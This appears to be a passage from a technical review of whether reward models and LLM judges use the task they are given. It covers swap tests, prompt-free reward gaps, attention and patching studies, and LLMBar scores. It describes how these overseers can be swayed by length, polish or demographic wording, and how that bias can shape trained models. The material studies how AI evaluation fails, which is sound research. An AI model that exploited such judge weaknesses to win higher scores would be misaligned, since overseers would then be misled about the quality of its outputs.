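Neither team repeated the best-of-N experiment with questions removed and swapped, so the evidence for the selection losses comes only from the original study. Most work on process reward models varies the solution instead. Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, altered 4,687 solutions by padding them, reordering them and adding confident phrases to test five such models, but left every question unchanged. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, used standard measures such as ProcessBench and best-of-N accuracy. Some verifiers do not receive the question. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes prompts that omit it to reduce overthinking, so that the verifier only compares a final answer with a reference answer.

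Newer verifiers write out long reasoning before giving a verdict, and their instructions often refer to the question. One of the two verifiers in *AgentV-RL* (2026) must analyse the question before it checks the steps, and the other must start from the final answer and trace it back to what the question gives. Such instructions may well help, but nobody appears to have published a test that deletes or swaps the question for such a mathematics verifier.

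### Solutions to a misread problem

One worry from the original study still stands, which is that a solver can misread a problem and then solve the misread version correctly. In Jeff's question, for example, he walks to work and back five times a week, but a solver might count only the trips to work. The arithmetic would be correct and every number would match the question, so a reward model could catch the error only by using the question and connecting the words "and back" with the missing factor of two.

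The tests with changed numbers don't show that reward models can notice small departures from a question's wording, because a model can catch a 3 that should be an 8 by matching digits. The results for unrelated questions are less reassuring, because Qwen's scores can only have dropped by 0.85 on average if they started at about 0.85 or higher, so solutions paired with an unrelated question probably kept more than half of their score. If so, a solution that departs from the question by two words may well pass. A direct test would change a phrase such as "there and back" to "there", keep all the numbers, and check whether previously correct solutions lose their high scores.

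## Do reward models trained on preferences use the prompt?

The reward models in the mathematics experiments estimate whether a solution is correct. Most reward models for chat assistants instead learn from people's choices between two outputs. Those choices reflect tone, detail and layout as well as accuracy. This trains a model to rank outputs as people did, whether or not it uses the task (which most papers on these models call the prompt).

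### Why training permits neglect

Each training example consists of a task x, the output y⁺ that people preferred and the output y⁻ that they rejected. The Bradley–Terry loss for the example is

L = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The function σ turns the reward gap into a predicted probability that a person prefers y⁺. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50% and a loss of 0.693. A gap of 4 gives a probability of 98.2% and a loss of about 0.018.

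Mao and colleagues point out that a model can reach such a gap without considering the task. There are so many possible outputs that a dataset rarely contains the same pair twice, so each pair usually appears with only one task. If the preferred output is longer and better organised, a model that scores only length and organisation can produce the gap of 4, and no example in the data contradicts its scores. The dataset would need to contain the same two outputs under another task, with people preferring the other one, to reveal that the model ignores the task.

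The loss also flattens as the gap grows. Its slope with respect to the gap is −0.5 at a gap of 0 but only −0.018 at a gap of 4, less than 4% as steep. So once the model has reached a gap of 4 from features of the outputs alone, training on that pair does little to teach it to also use the task.

Reward models can still learn to use the task. They start out as language models, which already relate questions to answers, and the task often helps to predict which output people will prefer. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters on 6,667 preference pairs, using either the Bradley–Terry loss or regression on the human rating of each output. Although every output in training appeared with its own task, substituting a random wrong task lowered the Bradley–Terry models' scores by an average of 1.9 standard deviations at the smaller size and 2.0 at the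 larger. The regression models were more sensitive to the mismatch, with average drops of 2.5 and 2.8.

### Gaps that survive a swap

Mao and colleagues tested QRM-Llama3-8B, an open reward model, on two preference datasets it was trained on. For each pair of outputs, they calculated the reward gap with the right task and with random tasks from the same dataset. With the random tasks, the gaps stayed centred near their original values.

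If the model had used the task, the gaps would have shrunk towards zero, so the result suggests that the outputs largely determine this model's preferences. The task could still affect individual pairs, because a gap can rise for some tasks and fall for others while its average stays the same. The model had also seen these pairs in training and may have memorised which output people preferred. If so, it would depend less on the task for these pairs than for new ones.

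### Splitting the reward gap in two

Mao and colleagues wanted to measure how much of the reward gap between two outputs comes from the outputs alone. They write the reward as r(x, y) = r₁(x, y) + r₂(y), where r₁ is the prompt-related reward and r₂ is the prompt-free reward. The gap splits in the same way, and its prompt-free part shows which output the model would score higher, and by how much, without the prompt.

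Averaging each output's reward over many tasks may be easier, but it can give the wrong r₂, because Bradley–Terry training does not put rewards for different tasks on a common scale and a few extreme rewards can dominate the average. In one of their examples, output A gets a reward of 1,000,000 on one task in a thousand and 0 on all the others, while output B gets 0 on that one task and 1 on the others. A's average is 1,000 and B's is 0.999, although B gets the higher reward on 99.9% of tasks.

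Their method averages preference probabilities instead. Let Δ(x) be the reward gap between two outputs under task x. The prompt-free gap is the number d for which

average over x of σ(Δ(x) − d) = ½.

The remainder, Δ(x) − d, is the prompt-related gap. Averaged over the tasks, it favours neither output, so it can favour one only for a specific task. Mao and colleagues derive this condition from information theory. They require the prompt-related preference to share no information with the model's overall preference between the outputs and, within that constraint, to carry as much information as possible. A choice between two options carries the most information when both are equally likely, which is where the ½ comes from.

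For example, suppose that two tasks are equally likely and give gaps of +3 and −1. Subtracting d = 1 leaves +2 and −2. Since σ(2) is 0.881 and σ(−2) is 0.119, their average is exactly ½, so the prompt-free gap is 1 and the remainders are the prompt-related gaps. The first output is modestly favored when the prompt is ignored, but the second output is favored on the second task.

A binary search finds d without training another model. It works because the average probability always falls as d rises. If rewards lie between −4 and 4, a gap must lie between −8 and 8, so the search starts in the middle, at 0. The average probability there is 0.611, which is above the target of ½, so d must be above 0. The average is 0.138 at 4 and 0.389 at 2, both too low. The next midpoint is 1, where the average is ½, so d is 1.

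The answer depends on which tasks are averaged and how much weight each gets. In principle, a task's weight is the probability that it gave rise to these two outputs, which a developer can calculate with access to the model that wrote them. For other datasets, Mao and colleagues give the original task a fixed weight and divide the rest equally among the other sampled tasks. In the example, raising the weight of the task with the gap of +3 from 0.5 to 0.8 raises the prompt-free gap from 1 to about 2.5. At a weight of 1, the whole gap counts as prompt-free, whatever the reward model does with the task. A large prompt-free gap is thus partly a product of the assumptions, so the split doesn't directly measure neglect of the prompt. Mao and colleagues also acknowledge that real rewards may not be a simple sum of the two parts, so they don't use the prompt-related part as a score.

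### Training on pairs with small prompt-free gaps

The method uses the split to choose which pairs to train on. At each step, it calculates the prompt-free gap between the preferred and rejected outputs for a sample of pairs, then trains only on pairs where that gap is small or negative. If the prompt-free gap is negative, the model's general bias favours the output that people rejected, so raising the total gap must either weaken that bias or strengthen the part that depends on the task. A pair with a large positive prompt-free gap could only reinforce the bias, so it goes back into the pool for a limited number of later attempts. The method updates the cutoff between small and large gaps during training by dividing each sample into two clusters and keeping a running average of the boundary between them.

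Two of the experiments trained a small, one-billion-parameter model on data that could mislead it, then tested it on RewardBench, a benchmark of output pairs with known preferences. In one dataset, people had preferred the longer output in 80% of pairs. Ordinary training gave an average accuracy of 50.6%, and the new method gave 55.8%. For the other dataset, Mao and colleagues took half of the original pairs and added a reversed copy of each. If people had preferred the longer output, the copy's task ended with a request for the shortest possible response, and the shorter output became the preferred one. A model could learn both versions only by using the added request. Ordinary training scored 52.0% without the copies and 46.4% with them. The new method scored 51.6% with them, avoiding nearly all of that drop.

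This last result may not mean that the model read the prompt. Mao and colleagues explain that their method gave priority to the original pairs, which were harder to learn than the copies. A model that mostly skipped the copies would also have avoided the damage, without learning to obey the added sentence. In their plots, both the copies and the originals end up with positive prompt-related gaps, which suggests that the model learned something from the sentence, but RewardBench accuracy can't show whether it avoided the damage by obeying the sentence or by skipping the copies.

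On 300,000 ordinary preference pairs, the method raised RewardBench accuracy from 72% to 82% for a model built on Llama 3 8B, and from 66% to 75% for one built on Mistral 7B. A competing method, RRM, which adds mismatched tasks and outputs to the training data, reached 77% and 70%. The better reward models also chose better outputs. When a reward model trained on a different dataset picked the best of 32 outputs, the length-adjusted win rate on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 rose from 35.8% to 44.7%.

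These gains are useful, but they come from ordinary benchmarks, where agreement with human preferences is only weak evidence that a model reads the task. Mao and colleagues don't report repeating the original swap on the improved models, which would have tested this directly.

### Evidence that the task matters

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's results suggest that reward models do use the prompt. They used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated four outputs for each of 378 tasks, and compared each task's mean reward model score with its mean human rating. For six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the correlation across tasks was between 0.40 and 0.58. When they replaced every task with one fixed instruction, the correlation fell to between −0.03 and 0.15.

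That correlation is about the level of the scores, whereas Mao and colleagues' swap test is about gaps between the scores of outputs for one task, so a model could produce both results. The same experiments also contain evidence about gaps. The table shows each model's mismatch penalty for random wrong tasks, in standard deviations, and a slope. The slope is how many standard deviations higher the model scores an output when people rated it one standard deviation above the other outputs for the same task.

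| Reward model | Trained on | Mismatch penalty | Slope, own task | Slope, wrong task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | choices | 3.45 | 0.39 | −0.15 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | choices | 3.05 | 0.34 | −0.22 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | choices | 1.19 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | ratings | 3.95 | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | ratings | 2.63 | 0.41 | −0.17 |
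| DPA-Mistral-7B | ratings | 3.57 | 0.54 | 0.26 |

The penalties for a wrong task are large. Five of the models scored 98% or 99% of outputs higher with the correct task than with any of four wrong ones, and Tulu did so for 88%. Guessing would give 20%. Larger models did not reliably give larger penalties. The penalty was 3.79 for a 72-billion-parameter reward model but only 1.99 for a 70-billion-parameter one.

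The slopes are harder to reconcile with Mao and colleagues' result. Under a wrong task, every slope fell by at least half, and three became negative. If the gaps had stayed centred on their original values, the outputs people preferred would still have scored higher on average. Perhaps a detailed, specific answer looks more out of place beside an unrelated task than a vague one does. The two papers also tested different models. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski did not choose their pairs from the models' training data, though some models may have seen some of the pairs, so memorised preferences might explain some of the difference. In any case, the stable gaps of QRM-Llama3-8B are not typical of these six models.

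Subtler changes to the task give similar evidence. For Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the penalty was about 3.4 for a random task, 2.67 for a variant from another domain, 1.15 for a narrower question and 1.00 for a broader one. The last two are probably smaller because the output still answers at least part of the new question. The model scored the output higher with the original task than with the broader question 95% of the time, but higher than with the narrower question only 77% of the time. The other five models showed the same pattern. They seem to penalize an output more consistently when it leaves out part of what the user asked for than when it includes more than that.

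Earlier messages in a conversation also affect the score. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski kept only the user's last message, the score of the final output changed by an average of 0.57 to 1.08 standard deviations, depending on the model.

### Why scores cluster when the task is gone

Even when all outputs were scored with the same fixed instruction, those written for the same task tended to get similar scores. They share a subject, and often a length, format and level of difficulty, so a reward model with a general preference about any of these will score them alike. Many outputs also restate enough of the request for the model to infer it.

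Simple features account for only part of this. On HelpSteer2, a related dataset, differences between tasks accounted for 0.34 to 0.64 of the variance in the six models' scores. Adjusting for length lowered this share by at most 0.05, and statistical models based on sentence embeddings and other text features lowered it by at most 0.10. The reward models themselves extract more from the outputs. For three of them, their internal state under the fixed instruction predicted 38% to 65% of the variation in tasks' mean scores under normal conditions.

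But scores can still cluster by task even when the tasks' mean scores change. On HelpSteer, the correlation between the tasks' mean scores with and without the real task was 0.20 or lower for five of the six models and 0.54 for Tulu. Without the real task, the between-task share rose from 0.49 for ArmoRM and 0.45 for DPA-Mistral to 0.79 for both, perhaps because the models had less basis for distinguishing between outputs written for the same task.

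The results for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 need the same caution. These are general models acting as judges, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski averaged ten ratings from them for each output. On HelpSteer, removing the task changed the between-task share from 0.60 to 0.61 for Sonnet and from 0.55 to 0.61 for Haiku. These small changes don't show that the judges ignored the task. The paper reports no mismatch penalty for either model, so we can't tell from it how much they use the task.

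Modrzejewski and Radzikowski do show that the level of the models' scores is informative. People rated the HelpSteer outputs from 0 to 4. The 30% of outputs that each judge scored highest had a mean rating of 3.23 for Sonnet and 3.26 for Haiku, against 2.83 for a random selection. The researchers then subtracted from each score the average that the judge gave to twelve other outputs for the same task, which leaves every ranking within a task unchanged. The mean rating of the selected outputs fell by 0.10 points for Sonnet and 0.22 for Haiku. It also fell for all six reward models, by between 0.07 and 0.33 points. This is a little surprising for the three trained on choices, since their training didn't require scores to be comparable between tasks.

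### When the task states a preference

A reward model needs to use more of the task's detail to choose among several reasonable answers than to notice that an answer doesn't match the task. *RMGAP* tests this with its matched groups, in which each task states what kind of answer the user wants. For each of the 1,097 groups, language models wrote four responses to the same request, with different combinations of formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. Another model then wrote a new task for each response, describing a situation that suited that response better than the other three. The benchmark checks mathematical answers and code for correctness, so those responses differ in style rather than accuracy.

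A model that ignored the task would get 50% of head-to-head comparisons right and pick the right response out of four 25% of the time. Of the 24 models tested, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B had the highest score on head-to-head comparisons, at 70%, but it picked the right response out of four only 49.2% of the time. Qwen3-235B, a much larger general model that ranked all four responses at once, did so 49.3% of the time. Tulu's reward model got 62.7% of comparisons right and picked the right response 39.3% of the time.

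Two models trained with DPO, which derives an implicit reward from the probabilities a model gives its outputs, were close to blind. They won 54% and 55% of comparisons and chose the right response 30% and 31% of the time. Qwen2.5-7B, rating responses one at a time, won only 44%, below what a blind model would get. The benchmark counts ties as errors, so the low score could come from ties on a coarse rating scale rather than a preference for the wrong responses.

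*RMGAP* also rewords each task twice and checks whether the ranking of the four responses stays the same. For Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the ranking stayed the same in 58% of cases. This measure is useful only alongside accuracy, because a model that ignored the task would score 100%. The two DPO models were about as consistent, at 56% and 59%, although they barely used the stated preference.

The scores also varied by subject. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B chose the right response 56% of the time in chat and 42% in mathematics and coding, where correct answers can differ less in style. The model may have scored low there because the responses were hard to tell apart, not because it didn't read the task. Language models wrote both the tasks and the responses, so real users' preferences might be easier or harder to follow.

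### The same output for a different user

A reward model's scores can also depend on parts of the task that should make no difference. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, built pairs of tasks that differed only in whether they described a person as black or white, or as female or male. They kept the pairs where the description should not affect the answer, such as a request for cooking instructions. A language model wrote 16 outputs for each task, and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scored every output under both versions. The comparison included only outputs that needed no rewording between versions, so the reward model scored identical text under both.

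The same output scored higher with the white version of the task 69% of the time and with the male version 74% of the time. The average differences were 0.243 and 0.236 on the model's own scale. Demir and colleagues then separated the outputs by the version they were written for. Scoring under the white version instead of the black one added 0.331 to outputs written for the white version and 0.153 to outputs written for the black version. The average of these gains, 0.242, is a constant shift in favour of the white version. Half their difference, 0.089, is a bonus that an output gets when it appears with the version it was written for. For gender, the gains were 0.379 and 0.088, so the shift was 0.234 and the bonus 0.146.

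The constant shift cancels whenever a developer compares outputs for the same task, but the bonus does not, because it depends on the output. During reinforcement learning, the bonus can teach a model to write differently for men and women even when the request is the same, so using the task more is not always an improvement. Demir and colleagues trained a small model against this reward model with GRPO, a method that compares outputs only within a task. The answers became more helpful, but the model's decisions on a discrimination benchmark came to depend more on the race and gender of the person described.

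### Level without ranking

A reward model can react strongly to the task and still make little use of it when choosing between outputs, partly because the right task can raise the scores of good and bad attempts alike. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski broke down the variation in scores across right, wrong and generic tasks. Whether an output appeared with its own task had 4 to 18 times as much effect as which output the model was scoring. All genuine attempts at a task have this advantage, so it may do little to separate good ones from bad.

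Tulu comes closest to this pattern. On HelpSteer2, replacing the task with a random wrong one lowered its scores by 1.09 standard deviations, but its slope fell only from 0.30 to 0.23, so it still favoured much the same outputs. On HelpSteer, however, its slope fell by more than half. The other five models' slopes fell sharply on both datasets, so the task affected their rankings as well as the level of their scores.

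The size of the mismatch penalty is a poor guide to how well a model follows a stated preference, at least among the four models that also appear in *RMGAP*. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B had a penalty of 3.16 on HelpSteer2 and won 70% of the comparisons in *RMGAP*, URM had 3.25 and won 67%, and the older Skywork model had 3.60 and won 65%. Among these three, models with larger penalties won fewer comparisons. But Tulu's penalty was less than a third of the older Skywork model's, and it won only two percentage points fewer comparisons.

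## What do attention patterns show?

The tests described so far use only an overseer's inputs and verdicts. With an open model, researchers can also examine the computation in between. The easiest part to inspect is attention, the mechanism that moves information between the words of a text in a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. If a reward model's attention mostly skipped the task, that might explain why its scores can change little when the task is removed.

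### From text to score

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers, called a state, for each token. In every layer it computes a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector v from each state. The attention weight from token i to token j is

αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d),

where d is the length of the vectors. Token i's weights add up to 1, and the model updates its state with the values of the other tokens in proportion to these weights. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called attention heads. A second component, the MLP, then processes each token's state separately.

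Most language models also have a causal mask, which sets αᵢⱼ to zero whenever token j comes after token i. Without it, a model learning to predict the next token could simply copy it. Reward models built on these models usually inherit the mask, so only the last token can attend to the whole text. Developers therefore usually compute the score from the last token's state, with a single linear layer. *You Only Judge Once* (2026), which scores several outputs in one pass, likewise uses each output's last token as a summary of that output.

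### Late attention and wrong decisions

*Alleviating Attention Hacking in Discriminative Reward Modeling through Interaction Distillation* (Zang, 2025) argues that this design makes reward models concentrate on the end of the text and lose track of the task. Zang trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations in which people chose the more helpful or less harmful reply, and divided each test sequence of task and output into ten equal stages. Cumulative attention rose fairly steadily across the stages when the model preferred the right output, but jumped in the late stages when it preferred the wrong one. In a second test, Zang masked the stages one by one from the start. Accuracy stayed about the same until 80% of the sequence was masked, then fell sharply.

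The masking test is hard to interpret because each stage can remove parts of the task, the output or both. If a 20-token question has a 180-token answer, the first tenth masked is the whole task, and the next seven tenths are all output. If a 180-token conversation ends in a 20-token reply, the whole reply is still visible when 80% of the text is masked. Neither the flat part of the curve nor the drop measures the effect of the task alone. The flat part suggests that the model could match people's choices without most of the task, but, as with deletion tests, this is not evidence that the model ignores the task when it is present. A cleaner test would mask only the task and compare the result with masking an equal number of output tokens.

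The attention spikes are a correlation. Difficult pairs, or pairs with unusually long outputs, might cause both the spikes and the errors.

### What the mask prevents

Zang blames the causal mask, which prevents tokens from attending to later tokens. The paper wrongly describes it as preventing interaction with preceding tokens. If the task is "What is 15% of 80?" and the output ends in "12.", the "12" and the full stop can both attend to the "80", but the "80" cannot attend to the "12". The mask may still be a disadvantage, because the model has to process the task tokens without any information about the output and cannot revise their states afterwards. But it can compare the task and the output at the output tokens.

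The causal mask was also the same for right and wrong decisions, so it cannot by itself explain why attention differed between them. All six reward models in Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's swap tests were built on language models with causal masks, yet their scores clearly fell when the task was wrong.

Even if the last token did not attend to the task, the score could still depend on it. In an early layer, the "12" might attend to the "80", and its state might then reflect whether the two fit together. In a later layer, the last token could get this information from the "12" alone. An attention map of that later layer would show no attention from the last token to the task.

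A judge that writes out its reasoning has an even longer indirect route, because its verdict can draw on its own notes. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a judge trained to keep its assessment of one criterion from affecting that of another. Across ten test items, the share of attention that each part of the analysis gave to itself rose from 62% to 81%. This increase accompanied better separation of the criteria, so more attention to the judge's own text need not mean that it is neglecting the task.

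### Interaction distillation

Zang's remedy trains the reward model to imitate the attention of a smaller model without a causal mask. The teacher is DeBERTa-large, fine-tuned on SNLI, a dataset for deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It receives the preferred and rejected sequences joined together, so every token can attend to every other. Its attention map has four blocks: two within the sequences and two between them. From the reward model's own queries and keys, the method calculates what the same four blocks would look like without a mask. It then adds a penalty for their distance from the teacher's blocks:

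L = L_preference + η · L_attention.

The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, and η sets the weight of the penalty. By default, the penalty uses only the last layer's attention. Training takes about 5% longer per batch. The finished model still applies the mask and processes each output separately when scoring, so the unmasked attention is used only as a training target.

The method raised the reward model's average accuracy on six preference tests to 68.1%, compared with 64.8% for standard training and 66.9% for the best competing method. (The paper's text gives 68.25%, which fits its ablation results better.) On RewardBench's Chat-Hard section, which consists mostly of LLMBar pairs, accuracy rose from 50.0% to 54.6%, still close to chance.

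Zang also used the reward models to train chat models and had GPT-4o compare their answers. The table shows how often the chat model trained with interaction distillation won against the one trained with a standard reward model, excluding ties.

| Version of the method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 60.7% | 65.6% |
| Without the blocks between sequences | 58.4% | 63.0% |
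| Without the blocks within sequences | 52.5% | 57.2% |
| Teacher not fine-tuned on SNLI | 54.1% | 61.3% |

Because the loss was larger without the within-sequence blocks, Zang concludes that attending to the prompt matters more than comparing the two outputs token by token. But those blocks also contain attention from output tokens to other output tokens, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of attending to the prompt. The last row counts against the theory that missing attention is the main problem. A teacher without the fine-tuning also has no causal mask, but it lost about 40% of the average margin above 50%. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from what the teacher learned about comparing sentences. A swap test before and after distillation would show whether the reward model had come to depend more on the task.

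### Is attention an explanation?

Researchers argued about what attention weights can explain long before anyone applied them to reward models. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested recurrent networks, an older type of language model, that had a single attention layer. If attention identified the words responsible for a prediction, it should agree with other measures of importance, such as how much the prediction changes when a word is left out. The agreement was weak. The rank correlation between attention and the leave-one-out measure was about 0.3 for film reviews and 0.16 for questions about news articles.

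They also looked for different attention weights that would give the same prediction. In one negative review, the model attended strongly to "waste". Moving the attention to words such as "was" left the predicted probability of a positive review at 0.01.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but rejected the argument from alternative weights. A model computes its attention with parameters learned together with the rest of the network, whereas Jain and Wallace changed the weights by hand, separately for each text. Finding other weights that give the same answer shows only that attention is not the sole possible explanation.

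Their own tests gave mixed results. On one news dataset, forcing attention to be equal across all words lowered the F1 score only from 0.964 to 0.960, so the learned attention weights contributed little there. They then transferred attention weights to a simpler network that processed each word in isolation. For identifying diabetes from hospital records, this network scored 0.753 with the learned weights, 0.404 with equal weights, and 0.503 with weights from a model trained to attend differently while making similar predictions. The learned weights evidently contained information about which words mattered. For classifying anaemia, though, the weights from the model trained to attend differently worked just as well as the learned ones.

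Both sides' results are compatible with the more modest conclusion of *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) that attention is a noisy indicator of importance. Such an indicator is too weak to establish whether an overseer uses the task, especially in a transformer with dozens of layers and many indirect routes for information.

An LLM judge's attention can be skewed toward the first tokens of an answer. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the attention from a judge's verdict to the two answers it was comparing. With one Llama 3 model, the first token of an answer received 12.55% of the attention and the second 3.35%, although answers averaged around 250 tokens and usually began with a stock phrase. Transformers often give early tokens a lot of attention regardless of content, an effect known as an attention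 sink. Huang and colleagues corrected for it and used the remaining weights to improve training, so attention can be useful without being a reliable explanation. Their method rescales the weights within each answer, which discards information about how much attention went to the task.

### Gradients and patching

Gradient attribution estimates how sensitive a verdict is to each token. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, apply it to a judge that receives a task, an output and a criterion, and answers "True" or "False". If eₜ is the vector that represents token t at the model's input, the token's attribution is

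bₜ = eₜ · ∇ₜ log p(verdict),

where ∇ₜ is the gradient with respect to eₜ. To a first approximation, bₜ is the amount by which the verdict's log-probability would fall if zeros replaced the token's vector. Zhang and colleagues use these values to divide the reward among the output's tokens during training. On the benchmark ResearchQA, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 68.9, against 65.9 when all tokens shared the same reward signal.

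They calculate attributions only for the output, since only the output's tokens need rewards. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) does the same with a process reward model. Extending the calculation to the task's tokens would take little extra compute. But a large attribution would not prove that the task affects the choice between outputs, since it could come from the part of the score that depends on the task alone. The gradient, with respect to the task, of the gap between two outputs' rewards would avoid this problem.

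Activation patching changes the computation instead of estimating its sensitivity. The experimenter runs the model on two inputs, copies an internal state from one run into the other and records how much the verdict changes. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey, calls such causal methods the gold standard for finding where a model does something. Estimates that take less compute can be badly wrong. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) studied two of the reward models from the swap tests above, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 and ArmoRM. Calculating each component's direct contribution to the score pointed mainly to the last few MLPs. For a Skywork pair that tested helpfulness, patching pointed to the first layers instead. The rank correlation between the two methods averaged −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM, though Nadaf patched only three pairs per model.

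Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, found a similar gap on a much larger scale. Across 41 judges, components' direct contributions had a correlation of 0.31 with the effects of disabling them. They traced 82% of the biased effect they studied to indirect routes through other components.

Vasava and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, come closer to testing whether a judge compares its inputs. They patched two judges of news summaries, Themis and Prometheus, after GPT-4o inserted a single error into each summary. Early layers registered the altered word, attention in the middle layers passed information about it to the last token, and later MLPs turned this into a rating. For wrong names and numbers, the effect of attention was concentrated at the altered word, which Vasava and Jiang interpret as the judge retrieving the fact from the article. That is plausible, but they changed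 only the summary, so the judge could have reacted to a name that looked odd in its context. They also kept only summaries whose rating changed when the error was inserted, which excludes errors the judges missed.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have patched a judge's task tokens while keeping the output fixed, or to have reported gradient attributions for them. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) used a gradient-based approximation to patching that can follow influence from one part of a prompt to another. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and judging task, restoring at most 200 connections recovered nearly all of the difference in rating between two inputs. They aimed to explain why judges give different verdicts in different answer formats rather than compare the influence of task and output. *How role-play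 shapes relevance judgment in zero-shot LLM rankers* (2025) patches between prompts that assign the judge different roles, so the instructions vary.

### What internal methods could add

In a reward model with a causal mask, the output can't affect the task tokens' states, because the task comes first. Replacing those states in every layer with the states from another task of the same length therefore has exactly the same effect as swapping the task. This complete patch can't reveal any dependence that the swap test missed, but patching only some of the states can show where the dependence arises. Suppose a reward model gives the output "12" a high score beside "15% of 80" and a low one beside "15% of 90". An experimenter could run the model on "15% of 90", replace the states for "90" with those for "80" from a given layer onwards, and measure how much the score rises. The model has finished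 transferring the number to later tokens at the layer after which this replacement no longer raises the score.

If the score is the same beside both tasks, there is no difference for a patch to restore. But the model's internal states might still reflect the mismatch, as Mukherjee and Sitaram's results on the adversarial part of LLMBar suggest. In that set, the more polished answer is usually the one that doesn't follow the instruction. The verdicts of 50 judges agreed with the human labels only 45.6% of the time, while a simple classifier trained on the judges' internal states reached 84.6%. Some of that accuracy came from length, since always choosing the shorter answer scores 79.9%. After the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the classifier still reached 68.6%, against 50.7% when trained on shuffled labels.

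The judges may therefore have registered which answer followed the instruction without basing their verdicts on it. The fault would then lie in how they reach a verdict rather than in how they read the task. But Mukherjee and Sitaram caution that a classifier may extract information the judge didn't use. The remaining signal might also come from properties of the answers that the nine features don't cover. Training the same classifier on runs with the instruction removed or swapped would test this. If accuracy stayed near 68.6%, the signal would not depend on the instruction.

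## Do LLM judges check answers against the task, the reference and the context?

Mukherjee and Sitaram's 50 judges did worse than chance on the adversarial pairs in LLMBar, a test set from 2023. The strongest judges of 2026 get about nine in ten of its pairs right, but some judges still in wide use do much worse.

### Answers to a neighbouring instruction

Of LLMBar's 419 pairs, 100 come from ordinary preference data and 319 are adversarial. Each pair in the largest adversarial group, which has 134 pairs, contains one answer to the given instruction and one answer to a similar instruction. To build these pairs, Zeng and colleagues took an instruction from a dataset and found the most similar other instruction in it, with a cutoff to exclude near-duplicates. A weak model, LLaMA-7B, answered the original instruction. The rival output was the dataset's existing answer to the similar instruction,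 written by a stronger model or a person. The researchers then checked by hand that the rival did not also suit the original instruction.

This is only half of a swap test, because judges see each pair under one instruction and not under the neighbouring one, where the right verdict would be the opposite. A judge can therefore do well through a bias that happens to favour the right outputs. For instance, always choosing the shorter output gets 79.9% of the adversarial pairs right. If judges saw each neighbour pair under both instructions, that rule would be right exactly half the time.

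Adding a few general rules to GPT-4's plain prompt, such as prioritising whether the output honestly carries out the instruction, raised its accuracy on the neighbour pairs from 64.2% to 78.7%. When GPT-4 also wrote its own criteria and answer before judging, it reached 85.4%. The rules were not specific to any task, so GPT-4 must have been able to detect many of the mismatches it had let pass. With the plain prompt, it apparently gave the instruction too little weight relative to the quality of the writing.

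Asking GPT-4 to reason in writing as well as follow the rules lowered its accuracy to 75.0%. Zeng and colleagues observed that the reasoning often favoured the more polished output. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, got a different result with small Qwen3 models, which are trained to reason. They tested the models on RewardBench's Chat-Hard section, which consists mostly of LLMBar pairs. Reasoning raised the accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter model from 60.1% to 78.8%, but that of the 0.6-billion-parameter model only from 44.5% to 46.6%, still below chance.

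### Scores in 2026

Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, ran current judges on all 419 pairs. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.4% with reasoning, and GPT-5.6 scored 89.6% with reasoning and 87.8% without. Claude Haiku 5.5, whose scores in Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's tests clustered by task even when it wasn't shown the task, scored 74.2%. All the judges had instructions to follow every explicit request and not to reward length, formatting or a confident tone, so the fair comparison is with GPT-4 under its best prompt, which averaged 87% weighted by the number of pairs. The top score has risen only about four points in three years, although GPT-5.6 matches GPT-4's score with an immediate verdict, where GPT-4 needed several steps. There is little room for improvement, since two experts agreed on 94% of a sample.

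Subramanian gives no separate score for the neighbour pairs, but we can work out a minimum from the total number of errors. Opus made 36 errors overall. Even if all of them were on the 134 neighbour pairs, it would have judged 73% of those pairs correctly, still more than GPT-4 did with a plain prompt.

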